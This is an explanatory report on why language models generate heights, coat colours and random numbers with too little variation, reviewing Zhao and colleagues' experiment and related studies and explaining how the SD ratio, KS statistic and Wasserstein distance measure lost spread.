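# Why language models generate heights, colours and other attributes with too little variation

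## How a language model produces a height or a colour

Large language models are computer programs that continue a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Companies and researchers also use them through programs that send the same request thousands of times and collect the replies. These replies often describe invented people, giving their sex, height or coat colour. Real adults differ in height by tens of centimetres. The heights a model generates often differ by only a few, and the coats tend to be one or two colours, even when the prompt (the text the user sends) specifies how the values should vary.

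Random numbers are the simplest example of the same pattern. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, 200 times for a random whole number between 1 and 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When asked for a number between 1 and 10, it answered 7 in 97% of them. A uniform draw would return 42 about 1% of the time and 7 about 10% of the time.

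### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

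Temperature enters just before that step. The software divides every logit by the temperature T, so that the probability of token i, with logit uᵢ, becomes

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and makes the probabilities more even. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a worked example in *Speech and Language Processing*, using the phrase "so long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens.

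| Next token | Logit | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Chance enters only at this step, when the software generates a random number and uses it to pick a token according to the probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. In the column for T = 1, a random number between 0 and 0.44 would select "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 would select "the", and so on up to 1. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the software picks the special token that ends a reply.

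Users cannot always change the temperature. AWS's documentation page *Request and Response* gives a default of 1 and a range of 0 to 1 for the Claude models that accept the setting, so users can sharpen the probabilities but not flatten them. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards the setting has no effect, according to OpenRouter, which resells access to models. A developer's error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, shows that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default of 1.

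### Why a random draw can keep returning the same height

A random draw produces varied answers only if the probability is spread across several of them. Suppose that a model, asked for an adult's height, gives "170 cm" a probability of 0.95. About 95 of 100 calls will then return 170 cm, and a user who makes ten calls has a 60% chance of seeing only that height. This happens even if the random number generator is flawless. A moderate rise in temperature doesn't change much. If the remaining 0.05 belongs to a single other height, and each height is one token, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 only lowers the probability of 170 cm to about 0.81.

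*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) found such lopsided probabilities in gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, in the version trained to follow instructions. The paper computed each number's probability directly from the logits, which removes the noise of repeated sampling. When the model was asked for a random integer between 1 and 30 and its reply was fixed to begin with "Answer:", the integer 17 had a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places.

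A further difficulty, which Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, is that the random step chooses among tokens, whereas the user wants a random choice among heights, colours or actions. Tokens rarely correspond one to one with these values. Some models split a number such as 172 into several tokens, so the probability of the whole number is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "17" has probability 0.9 and "2" after it has probability 0.5, a reply beginning 172 has probability 0.45. For 172 cm to appear in its proper share of replies, the model has to produce token probabilities whose product equals that share, and the same applies to every other height. The sampling software does not check that these products are correct.

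### What the answers should look like

The standard for comparison is the target distribution, which lists the possible values and how often each should occur. The running example comes from *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), which asked models for adult heights that follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm.

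The mean is the average. The standard deviation (SD) describes how far values typically lie from the mean, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from it. With an SD of 10 cm, about 68% of heights should fall between 159 and 179 cm and about 95% between 149 and 189 cm. The prompt gave both ranges. The mode is the most frequent value, here 169 cm. The cumulative distribution gives, for each height, the share of people who are that tall or shorter: about 16% at 159 cm, 50% at 169 cm and 84% at 179 cm. Plotted as a curve, it climbs gradually from 0 to 1. If a model always returned 169 cm, the curve would jump from 0 to 1 at that height. The model's mean would still be exactly right, so the mean alone cannot reveal the lack of variation.

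A distribution of colours is described by the share of each colour, because colours have no mean or standard deviation. For coats, Zhao and colleagues set a target of seven colours with equal probability, or about 14.3% each.

A user can write the target distribution into the prompt, as in these two cases, or leave the model to supply it. A request for "the height of an adult in France" contains no figures, so a sensible spread can come only from what the model learned in training. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes probabilistic miscalibration, in which outputs miss a distribution that the prompt specifies, from distributional miscalibration, in which outputs cover too little of the range of valid answers. When the prompt contains no figures, a narrow set of heights could mean that the model has learned the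 wrong facts about the population, but that is a poor explanation when the prompt gives the mean and SD.

Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They prompted it with a target of 70% A and 30% B, and all 200 separate calls returned A. When they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call, it returned 0.70 and 0.30.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that, when told to translate "The small dog" into French, continued with "The small dog crossed the road." Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked the better one, and often on problems with checkable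 answers. In this report, an "instruction-tuned model" is any model that has had such further training, which includes practically all those behind public chatbots.

The base version of a model and the version with further training can assign very different probabilities to the possible answers to a request, which affects how varied their answers are. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo3-7B, an open model, for a random digit and read off the probabilities of 0 to 9. In the base version, each digit had a probability between 5% and 14%. In the version further trained for reasoning, which they made answer without its usual working, the digit 3 had a probability of 69%.

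### One value per call, or a long list

There are two common ways to collect a thousand heights, and Zhao and colleagues used both in their tests of random numbers. One is to make independent requests, a thousand separate calls that each return one value. No call has any record of the others, so the model starts from the same prompt every time and arrives at the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Making more calls gives a better estimate of those probabilities but does not spread them over a wider range of values. Using other models may not help much either. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares short answers from 105 models, concludes that the models are so alike that consulting three assistants amounts to sampling three times from nearly one distribution.

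In batch generation, a single call returns the whole list, so the probabilities for each new height depend on the heights already listed. After several heights near 170 cm, 155 cm can become more likely, much as a person inventing a list would add a short adult after several of average height. A well-spread list therefore does not show that the same model's answers would be well spread over separate calls.

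### Two ways to lose variety

Variance collapse means that numerical outputs vary much less than the target distribution. Zhao and colleagues use the term for the heights their six models generated, which had standard deviations between 0.9 and 5.6 cm when the target was 10 cm. Mode concentration means that most outputs fall on one or a few values or categories. For example, Llama-3.3 made 96% of its coats green. Zhao and colleagues call this "mode collapse".

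Repeating a few favourite values and having too small a spread are separate problems, and a model's numbers can have either one alone. Suppose a model returns 159 cm in half of its calls and 179 cm in the other half. The mean of 169 cm and the SD of 10 cm are exactly right, but the generated population contains only two heights. A second model might spread its answers evenly over the whole centimetres from 164 to 174. No height takes more than a tenth of the answers, but the SD is only about 3 cm and nobody is short or tall. A test of the SD alone would pass the first model, and a test for favourite values alone could pass the second.

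"Model collapse", despite its similar name, is a different phenomenon: the degradation of models that learn from text which other models have generated.

### Who needs the variation

Too little variation is a problem when people treat many outputs as a sample, but not when someone wants one plausible character for a story. Developers who generate test data need unusual values as well as typical ones, because a form or a clothing-size calculator that works for adults of 170 cm may fail for one of 195 cm. People who build image collections by having language models write prompts for an image generator may want set proportions of sexes, ethnic groups or clothing. Writers of multiple-choice questions need to vary the position of the correct answer so that students can't gain marks by noticing a pattern. When Zhao and colleagues told six models to spread the correct answers of medical questions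 evenly over positions A to D, GPT-4o placed 46.8% of them at B and 5.5% at D.

In security, too little variation can do more harm. Gu and colleagues set up a patrol agent that had to choose one of four servers to inspect, with instructions to select each equally often. An attacker who studies the agent's past choices will attack the server it inspects least. This attack succeeds 75% of the time against an even patrol, but it succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against three Gemini models.

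Simulated people are the largest case of this problem. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) lists uses for models that answer as a described person, or persona, including population simulation, survey modelling, marketing analysis and decision support. If the simulated respondents are too similar, a survey will understate disagreement and a market study will miss small groups of customers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which the answers of people's simulated "twins" had a smaller standard deviation than the people's own answers on 154 of 164 measures.

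Language models do not always produce too little variation. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared human answers with those of Gemini and GPT-5-mini and found that the simulated answers varied as much as the human ones or more on several questions, particularly about authority and social trust. Most of the additional variation came from differences between the personas' descriptions. Simulated people who shared a description disagreed with one another far less than real people who shared one.

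## The experiment on heights and coat colours

Zhao and colleagues at Harvard University ran two tests that provide the main figures on heights and coat colours. They released their paper in January 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the joint test, a model chose four attributes of a person at once: gender, race or ethnicity, height and coat colour. In the single-attribute test, it chose only one of the four.

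### The prompt

The joint test simulated the practical task of writing prompts for an image generator. The six models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout. Each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person wearing a coat, one per call. Temperature and top-p were both set to 1. Top-p can discard unlikely tokens, but at 1 it discards none.

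The prompt began with the four target distributions. It gave the normal distribution described earlier for height, including the mean of 169 cm, the SD of 10 cm and the ranges that contain 68% and 95% of people. It listed the coat colours as black, white, red, blue, green, yellow and brown, in that order, with equal probability. It then asked for one description and told the model twice to sample each attribute independently.

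Each reply had to start with the four chosen values in square brackets, followed by the description. The prompt included one example of the format, which described a Hispanic woman, 165 cm tall, in a blue wool coat.

A reader can detect the error only by comparing the thousand replies, because no single reply can break these instructions. A height of 172 cm is a reasonable draw from the target distribution, and so is a green coat.

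### Heights

The table gives the results of both tests. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the model's heights and the target, so 0 would be a perfect match. The single-attribute test did not include GPT-4o.

| Model | Joint: mean (cm) | Joint: SD (cm) | Joint: KS | Alone: mean (cm) | Alone: SD (cm) | Alone: KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 172.7 | 3.0 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
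| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 171.3 | 5.6 | 0.37 | 169.7 | 5.4 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 171.9 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 169.5 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 172.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 171.1 | 4.5 | 0.33 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 172.5 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 173.3 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 173.0 | 3.9 | 0.52 | 170.5 | 6.7 | 0.25 |
| Target | 169.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 169.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Every SD is smaller than the target's 10 cm. The SD ratios, which divide each SD by the target's, range from 0.09 to 0.56 in the joint test and from 0.07 to 0.67 in the single-attribute test. Chance cannot explain this, because a thousand heights drawn correctly from the target would almost always have an SD between 9.5 and 10.5 cm.

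The means are also too high, but by much less. They are off by 2.3 to 4.0 cm in the joint test and 0.5 to 4.3 cm in the single-attribute test. The larger problem is the lack of short and tall people. Among 1,000 people drawn from the target, about 23 would be 189 cm or taller, and another 23 would be 149 cm or shorter. Because extreme values add so much to an SD, Llama-3.3's SD of 0.9 cm means that at most three in 1,000 of its people can be 189 cm or taller and at most one can be 149 cm or shorter, whatever the shape of its distribution.

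### Coat colours

Most of the models show mode concentration in the colours, though to very different degrees. The last column gives the combined share of each model's two most frequent colours, which would be 28.6% under the target distribution.

| Model and test | Black | White | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | Brown | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, joint | 1% | 3% | 28% | 0% | 54% | 11% | 4% | 82% |
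| DeepSeek-V3.2, joint | 8% | 15% | 23% | 1% | 28% | 13% | 11% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, alone | 2.0% | 6.2% | 15.2% | 27.8% | 26.1% | 17.2% | 5.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, joint | 2% | 2% | 39% | 20% | 28% | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, alone | 15.2% | 3.1% | 9.9% | 53.8% | 11.6% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, joint | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
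| Llama-4-Scout, joint | 4% | 8% | 1% | 19% | 55% | 7% | 7% | 74% |
| Llama-4-Scout, alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, joint | 0% | 0% | 54% | 2% | 29% | 14% | 1% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, alone | 0.0% | 0.1% | 18.9% | 3.6% | 65.5% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 84.4% |

In the joint test, green was the most frequent colour for four of the six models and red for the other two. Black is a common coat colour but never exceeded 8%, so the models were not simply reproducing what people wear.

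The problem is most severe in Llama-3.3 and mildest in DeepSeek. DeepSeek used all seven colours in both tests, and the shares of several colours were close to the target, but it still failed the statistical test for colour both times. In the joint test it chose green nearly twice as often as it should have and almost never chose blue. In the single-attribute test it chose both blue and green nearly twice as often as it should have and rarely chose black.

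Zhao and colleagues overstate the concentration of colours when they write that, in the single-attribute test, models placed more than 75% of their outputs on one or two colours. Their table supports this for Llama-3.3, Llama-4 and GPT-OSS, but the figure is about 54% for DeepSeek and 69% for Qwen3. The table appears to be sound, since recalculating the chi-square statistic from its shares gives the printed values for both DeepSeek (437.5) and Qwen3 (1373.1). This statistic is the squared gap between each colour's actual and expected count, divided by the expected count and summed over all colours. In all five models, two of the seven colours took more than half of the outputs.

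The paper gives a range for height of 7–67% of the target standard deviation in the single-attribute test, which matches the table.

### One attribute at a time

Choosing four attributes at once is harder than choosing one, but this cannot be the general cause of variance collapse, because asking for height alone increased the variation in only some models. The SD of Llama-3.3's heights rose from 0.9 to 4.5 cm, and that of GPT-OSS from 3.9 to 6.7 cm. But Qwen3's fell from 3.9 to 1.4 cm and Llama-4's from 1.5 to 0.7 cm, while DeepSeek's hardly changed.

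The order of the reply may explain why Qwen3's heights varied more in the joint test. There the model wrote the person's gender before the height, so the gender could influence the height. If a model makes men taller than women, the difference between them widens the overall spread. For two groups that have the same SD, the overall variance (the square of the SD) is

overall SD² = SD within each group² + p(1 − p)d²

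where p is the share of men and d is the difference between the average man and the average woman. About 29% of Qwen3's people were men. Suppose that its heights had an SD of 1.4 cm within each gender, as they did when it chose height alone, and that its men were 8 cm taller on average. The formula gives 1.96 + 13.26 = 15.2, and the square root of that is 3.9 cm, exactly the SD in the joint test.

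This is a conjecture, because the paper does not break heights down by gender. A gap of 8 cm would also violate the instruction to sample the attributes independently, so the wider spread would come from a second error. Llama-3.3 cannot have behaved this way, because with 32% men and an overall SD of 0.9 cm, the average heights of its men and women could differ by at most about 2 cm.

The most common coat colour also changed between the tests for every model except the two Llama models. For GPT-OSS, it changed from red to green. Blue rose from 1% to 28% of DeepSeek's coats and from 20% to 54% of Qwen3's. Green was the most common colour for both Llama models in both tests, and its share was higher when colour was the only attribute.

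A model that varies one attribute too little may still vary another widely, so testing a model's heights tells a developer little about its colours. When choosing a single attribute, Llama-3.3 produced heights with an SD of 4.5 cm, better than Qwen3 or Llama-4, but made 98% of its coats green. Qwen3's heights had an SD of only 1.4 cm, but it used every colour on the list.

The two tests may differ in more than the number of attributes, so comparing them requires some caution. Zhao and colleagues print the joint prompt in full, but say only that the single-attribute prompts contained the target distribution and sampling instructions. They also refer to 1,000 "independent samples" for each attribute without stating that each came from its own call. Results such as 98% green suggest separate calls, since a model writing a list can vary its answers.

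### Possible effects of the wording

All the joint results come from one prompt, which gave 165 cm and blue as an example. Language models might stay close to such an example, as people tend to give estimates close to a number they have just seen (an effect known as anchoring), but the results do not fit simple copying. Every model's mean height was over 169 cm, which is above the target, while the example was below it. No model used blue most often in the joint test, and four of the six used it for 2% of coats or fewer.

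The example may have pushed some models away from the values it contained. DeepSeek and Qwen3 chose blue much less often in the joint test, where the example was blue, than when they chose colour alone. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, the ethnicity in the example. Llama-4 chose both values more often in the joint test than in the single-attribute test, so the example may have drawn it towards them. Its share of blue coats was 19% against zero, and its share of Hispanic people was 43% against 6%. Running the joint prompt again with a different example, or with none, would show whether the example caused these differences, but the paper reports no such run.

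The order of the colours may also have influenced the results. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose evenly from left, right, up, down and fire, and the models favoured "up". When the order was changed to up, down, left, right, fire, they favoured "left" and "right". In both lists, the third option was among the favourites. The two leading colours in the coat prompt, red and green, were third and fifth in the list. Without a second ordering, the experiment can't show how much of the preference for green is due to the colour and how much to its position.

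These weaknesses affect what one can conclude about which values the models favour. They matter less for the finding that the models' answers vary too little, which appeared in every model and in both tests. When the prompt asks for equal shares of each colour, 96% green is wrong regardless of how the example is worded or how the colours are ordered.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude from the joint test that models cannot follow a distribution when they must sample through natural language instead of giving plain numbers, but the test's design does not support that contrast. The model writes the height in brackets at the start of its reply, before any of the description, so the description cannot have distorted it. Models also did badly with plain numbers. In the same paper's benchmark of 15 distributions, 10 of 11 models failed on every distribution when each number came from a separate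 call.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) also report no repeated runs. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies their conference paper, they answer a question about error bars by pointing to statistics over 1,000 samples per condition. A sample of that size keeps random error small, but it cannot show whether the same service would give the same heights a month later.

### Later models

Newer models have superseded all six that were used in the joint test. Even when the paper appeared, its height test left out the most recent models its authors had access to, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-pro, which were used only in the benchmark of 15 distributions.

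The closest thing to a replication is an experiment by Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*. To get a baseline for a method of restoring the spread, they gave the joint task, with the same four targets, to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from the generation after Qwen3. They made 200 separate calls at temperature 1 and repeated the experiment five times.

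The heights had a mean of 169.6 cm, an SD of 6.2 cm and a KS statistic of 0.167. All three are closer to the target than those of any model in the original joint test, although the SD was still more than a third too small. The coats were 27.5% green, 23.2% blue, 19.3% red, 13.3% brown, 13.2% yellow, 2.6% black and 0.9% white. As in the original test, green was the most common colour and black and white were rare, but no colour dominated as green had for Llama-3.3. Across the five repeats, the SD of the heights typically varied by only 0.4 cm and the share of green by 3.4 percentage points, which suggests that repeating the original test over a short period would have changed little.

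One small model cannot show that newer models in general have improved, and results for plain numbers suggest the opposite. Guo and colleagues also asked five models for a number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Multiplying each number by 10 and adding 169 converts this target to the height target without changing the KS statistic. The statistic was 0.653 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.485 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.274 for Qwen3.5-9B. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on this measure than any of the six models in the joint height test. A model may treat a request for a random number differently from a request for a person, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a stronger model to produce more varied heights.

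Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, found a similar pattern over a much wider range of tasks. They set 448 problems, including named distributions, short programs with random output and everyday situations such as the number of faulty parts in an inspection, and made 100 separate calls for each. The pass threshold was lenient, since a model failed a problem only if a KS test found a gap between its answers and correct samples that correct sampling would produce less than once in 10,000 times. No model passed 40% of the problems. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while Qwen3.5-2B, a far smaller model, passed about 18%.

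## How lost spread is measured

The SD and the KS statistic can rank the same models differently because the SD measures only spread, while the KS statistic also depends on the mean and shape of the distribution. GPT-4o's heights in the joint test had an SD of 3.0 cm and a KS statistic of 0.51. When Qwen3 chose height alone, its heights had an SD of only 1.4 cm but a KS statistic of 0.50.

### The SD ratio

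The SD ratio is r = s / σ, where s is the SD of the model's outputs and σ is the SD of the target. For GPT-4o's heights, r is 0.30. The ratio has no units, so a developer can use it to compare the spread of heights with that of ages or incomes.

Even a perfect sampler would not return an SD of exactly 10 cm every time. For n independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the SD (the typical size of its chance variation) is about

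σ / √(2n)

With 1,000 draws from the height target, the standard error of the SD is 10 / √2000 = 0.22 cm. An SD of 5 cm would be more than 22 standard errors too low, so chance cannot explain it. Even 100 draws are enough to detect a collapse this large, because the standard error is then 0.71 cm and an SD of 5 cm would be seven standard errors too low.

The formula describes a correct sampler, so a tester can use it to check whether the target could have produced the data. It is a poor guide to how precise the model's own SD is, because a single unusual reply can dominate the SD. If 999 replies gave the same height and one gave a height 28 cm shorter, the SD would be 0.9 cm, the value for Llama-3.3 in the joint test. Without that one reply, it would be zero. A tester can check for this by resampling the collected replies many times and seeing how much the SD changes.

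### The KS statistic and its threshold

A cumulative curve built from data climbs in steps. For n heights, Fₙ(x) is the share that are x cm or shorter. The one-sample KS statistic compares it with the exact curve of the target, F:

D = the largest value of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| over all x

Guo and colleagues use this version. Zhao and colleagues use the two-sample version, which replaces F with the curve of a reference sample, in their case 1,000 draws from a standard software library. Because the reference sample varies by chance, its curve is typically off by 1.6 percentage points near the middle of the distribution.

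To use D as a test, we need to know how large a gap correct sampling would produce. For samples of m and n values, *Finite sampling inequalities* (2015) multiplies the gap by √(mn/(m + n)). If both samples come from the same continuous distribution, the scaled gap behaves in large samples like the greatest distance from zero of a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. This holds for any continuous distribution, so the same threshold works for heights, ages and incomes.

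The probability that the scaled gap exceeds a value c is about 2e^(−2c²), as long as c is not small. Setting this to 1% gives

c = √(ln(200) / 2) = 1.63

For two samples of 1,000, the scaling factor is √500 = 22.4, so the threshold for the KS statistic D is 1.63 / 22.4 = 0.073. Correct sampling would exceed this threshold only once in a hundred tests. For the one-sample test, the factor is √1000 = 31.6 and the threshold falls to 0.051, because there is no reference sample to add noise. The smallest D that Zhao and colleagues found for heights in either test was 0.21, almost three times the two-sample threshold.

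### Why the p-value is a poor measure of size

The p-value is the probability that correct sampling would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. It depends on the number of draws as well as on the gap:

p ≈ 2e^(−2D²mn/(m + n))

Suppose that D is 0.10. The model passes with two samples of 100, where p is about 0.7, but fails with two samples of 1,000, where p is about 0.00009, even though the gap between the curves is the same. Guo and colleagues therefore report D itself when they compare methods.

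Very small p-values can also hide large differences between models. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu and colleagues asked models for draws from a normal distribution in 1,024 separate calls. The p-values were about 2 × 10⁻⁴² for Gemini 3 Pro and 3 × 10⁻¹⁹⁹ for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes both as almost zero. If the tests were one-sample, these p-values correspond to KS statistics of about 0.22 for Gemini 3 Pro and a little under 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

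Some researchers try to allow for large samples by choosing a stricter significance level. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Play Dice?*, used 1% instead of 5% because they considered their samples of 100 large, and Zhao and colleagues kept the 1% level for samples of 1,000. This adjustment is too small to offset the effect of larger samples. Moving from 5% to 1% raises the threshold for D by a fifth, while increasing each sample from 100 draws to 1,000 cuts it by more than two thirds, from 0.23 to 0.073.

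The choice of significance level can still change whether a model passes when its result is close to the threshold. When Kimi-K2 wrote whole lists of numbers, it passed on two of Zhao and colleagues' 15 distributions at the 5% level, three at 1% and five at 0.5%.

### How lost spread alone affects the KS statistic

Suppose that a model's heights follow a normal curve with the correct mean but an SD ratio of r. If x is the distance from the mean in target SDs, the gap between the two cumulative curves is

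Φ(x / r) − Φ(x)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The gap is widest where the two bell curves cross, because up to that point the narrower curve gains probability faster. They cross at

x² = 2r² ln(1/r) / (1 − r²)

Putting this x into the first formula gives the KS statistic.

| SD ratio | KS statistic | Distance of the widest gap from the mean |
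|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 9.5 cm |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 8.3 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 6.8 cm |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 cm |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.2 cm |
| 0 (limit) | 0.50 | 0 cm |

The KS statistic rises slowly at first as a model's spread falls below the target's. A model with an SD of 8 cm would have a KS statistic of only 0.05 and could easily pass a test with two samples of 1,000, although its SD would be nine standard errors too low. Much worse results can pass when the samples are smaller. Abaskohi and colleagues use a lenient test that compares 100 outputs with 10,000 reference draws and has a KS threshold of about 0.22. If the target is normal, a model with half the correct SD would usually pass this test.

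Lost spread alone can produce a gap of at most 0.5. If the gap is larger, then at some height one curve is above one half and the other is below it, so the medians must differ. Claude Opus 4.6's KS statistic for normally distributed numbers was 0.653, so its outputs must also have been off-centre.

### Breaking down GPT-4o's 0.51

The same method can show how much of a reported KS statistic comes from lost spread. The breakdown below uses the mean and SD that Zhao and colleagues published for GPT-4o in the joint test, but their paper does not include this calculation.

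| Assumption about GPT-4o's heights | KS statistic |
|---|---|
| Normal curve, mean 169 cm, SD 3.0 cm | 0.26 |
| Same curve with the mean moved to 172.7 cm | 0.40 |
| Same curve with heights rounded to whole centimetres | 0.42 |
| Reported value | 0.51 |

Lost spread accounts for about half of the reported value. The shift in the mean adds 0.14, because the model's curve starts to rise at a greater height. The widest gap is at 168 cm, where 46% of people in the target are at or below that height, compared with 6% in the shifted curve. The result is almost the same if the two causes are taken in the opposite order, with the shift alone producing 0.15 and the narrowing adding 0.25.

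Rounding explains another 0.02. The remaining 0.09 is too large to be chance variation in the reference sample, so it must come from the shape of the distribution. The most likely cause is heaping on a few heights. For example, an invented population with 3% of people at 165 cm, 44% at 170 cm, 47% at 175 cm and 6% at 178 cm has a mean of 172.7 cm, an SD of 3.0 cm and a KS statistic of 0.51, matching all three published figures for GPT-4o. The widest gap is just below 170 cm, with 54% of the target population under that height but only 3% of the invented one.

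Other shapes could produce the same three figures, so only a count of the individual heights would show the actual shape. There is direct evidence that other models can get the shape wrong. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for draws from a normal distribution, the answers clustered about half an SD above and below the mean instead of peaking at the mean. An extreme version for heights, with half the people at 164 cm and half at 174 cm, would have an SD of 5 cm and a KS statistic of 0.31, almost twice the value for a normal curve with the same SD.

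For Qwen3.5-9B, the small model in Guo and colleagues' replication, the SD of 6.2 cm and mean of 169.6 cm give a KS statistic of 0.13, compared with the reported 0.167. Rounding and chance variation in samples of 200 could account for most of the difference, so heaping is not needed to explain it.

### Wasserstein-1 distance

The KS statistic is a difference in probability at a single height. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, uses the whole range of heights and gives an answer in centimetres. It is the area between the two cumulative curves:

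W₁ = ∫ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| dx

Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, write the Wasserstein distance as the average absolute difference between matching quantiles. For height, one can line up a thousand people from the model and a thousand from the target, each group from shortest to tallest, and average the absolute difference in height between people in the same position.

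This makes the formula for two normal curves with equal means easy to derive. A person who is z SDs above the mean is 169 + 10z cm tall in the target and 169 + 3z cm tall in a model with an SD of 3 cm. The difference between them is 7z, ignoring its sign. The average size of z in a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so

W₁ = |σ₁ − σ₂| √(2/π) = 7 × 0.80 = 5.6 cm

Resin and colleagues give a formula for the Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) that also covers unequal means, and they split the distance exactly into shift and dispersion (their term for spread). For normal curves with GPT-4o's mean and SD, W₁ is 6.3 cm, with 5.6 cm from lost spread and 0.8 cm from the shift (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The shift accounts for about an eighth of W₁, compared with about a third of the KS statistic for the same two curves. W₁ is therefore more useful to a tester interested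 mainly in lost spread, because a moderate error in the mean affects it less than it affects the KS statistic.

Resin and colleagues also cite a way to split a related measure, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, into one term for each of the three causes. This measure is the average squared difference between partners, and it equals the squared difference in means, plus the squared difference in SDs, plus a remainder for shape. For the invented population above, the three terms are about 13.5, 48.6 and 6.8, so the shift makes up roughly 20% of the total, lost spread 70% and shape 10%. Computing the remainder requires the individual heights, not just their means and SDs.

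Even a thousand correctly sampled heights would be about 0.4 cm away from the target on average, because of sampling error. Zhao and colleagues describe the expected distance for independent requests as a fixed mismatch plus a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of requests.

W₁ is measured in the attribute's own units, so a distance of 5.6 cm for height cannot be compared directly with one of five years for age. Dividing each distance by the target SD removes the units. Abaskohi and colleagues instead subtract the distance expected by chance and divide by how much that distance varies by chance, which gives a score comparable across tasks. Like a p-value, however, this score depends on sample size, and it grows with larger samples even when the mismatch stays the same.

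### Errors that a single measure can miss

The table shows the three measures for invented populations of heights, using the same target as before. The values are for whole populations, so they have no sampling error.

| Population | SD ratio | KS statistic | W₁ (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rounded to 1 cm | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Correct, rounded to 5 cm | 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Correct, but nobody below 149 or above 189 cm | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
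| Evenly spread over whole centimetres from 164 to 174 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 5.25 |
| Half at 159 cm, half at 179 cm | 1.00 | 0.34 | 5.35 |
| Everyone 169 cm | 0 | 0.50 | 7.98 |
| Everyone 173 cm | 0 | 0.66 | 8.61 |

The SD ratio cannot detect a wrong shape. It is 1.00, a perfect score, for the population with only two heights. The KS statistic and W₁ do detect the error, but each is nearly the same for that population as for the one squeezed between 164 and 174 cm, and only the SD ratio distinguishes the two. The last two rows show why Qwen3's KS statistic could be as low as GPT-4o's. When nearly all the heights are the same, the KS statistic depends mostly on where that height lies in the target distribution, and Qwen3's mean of 169.5 cm was close to the centre.

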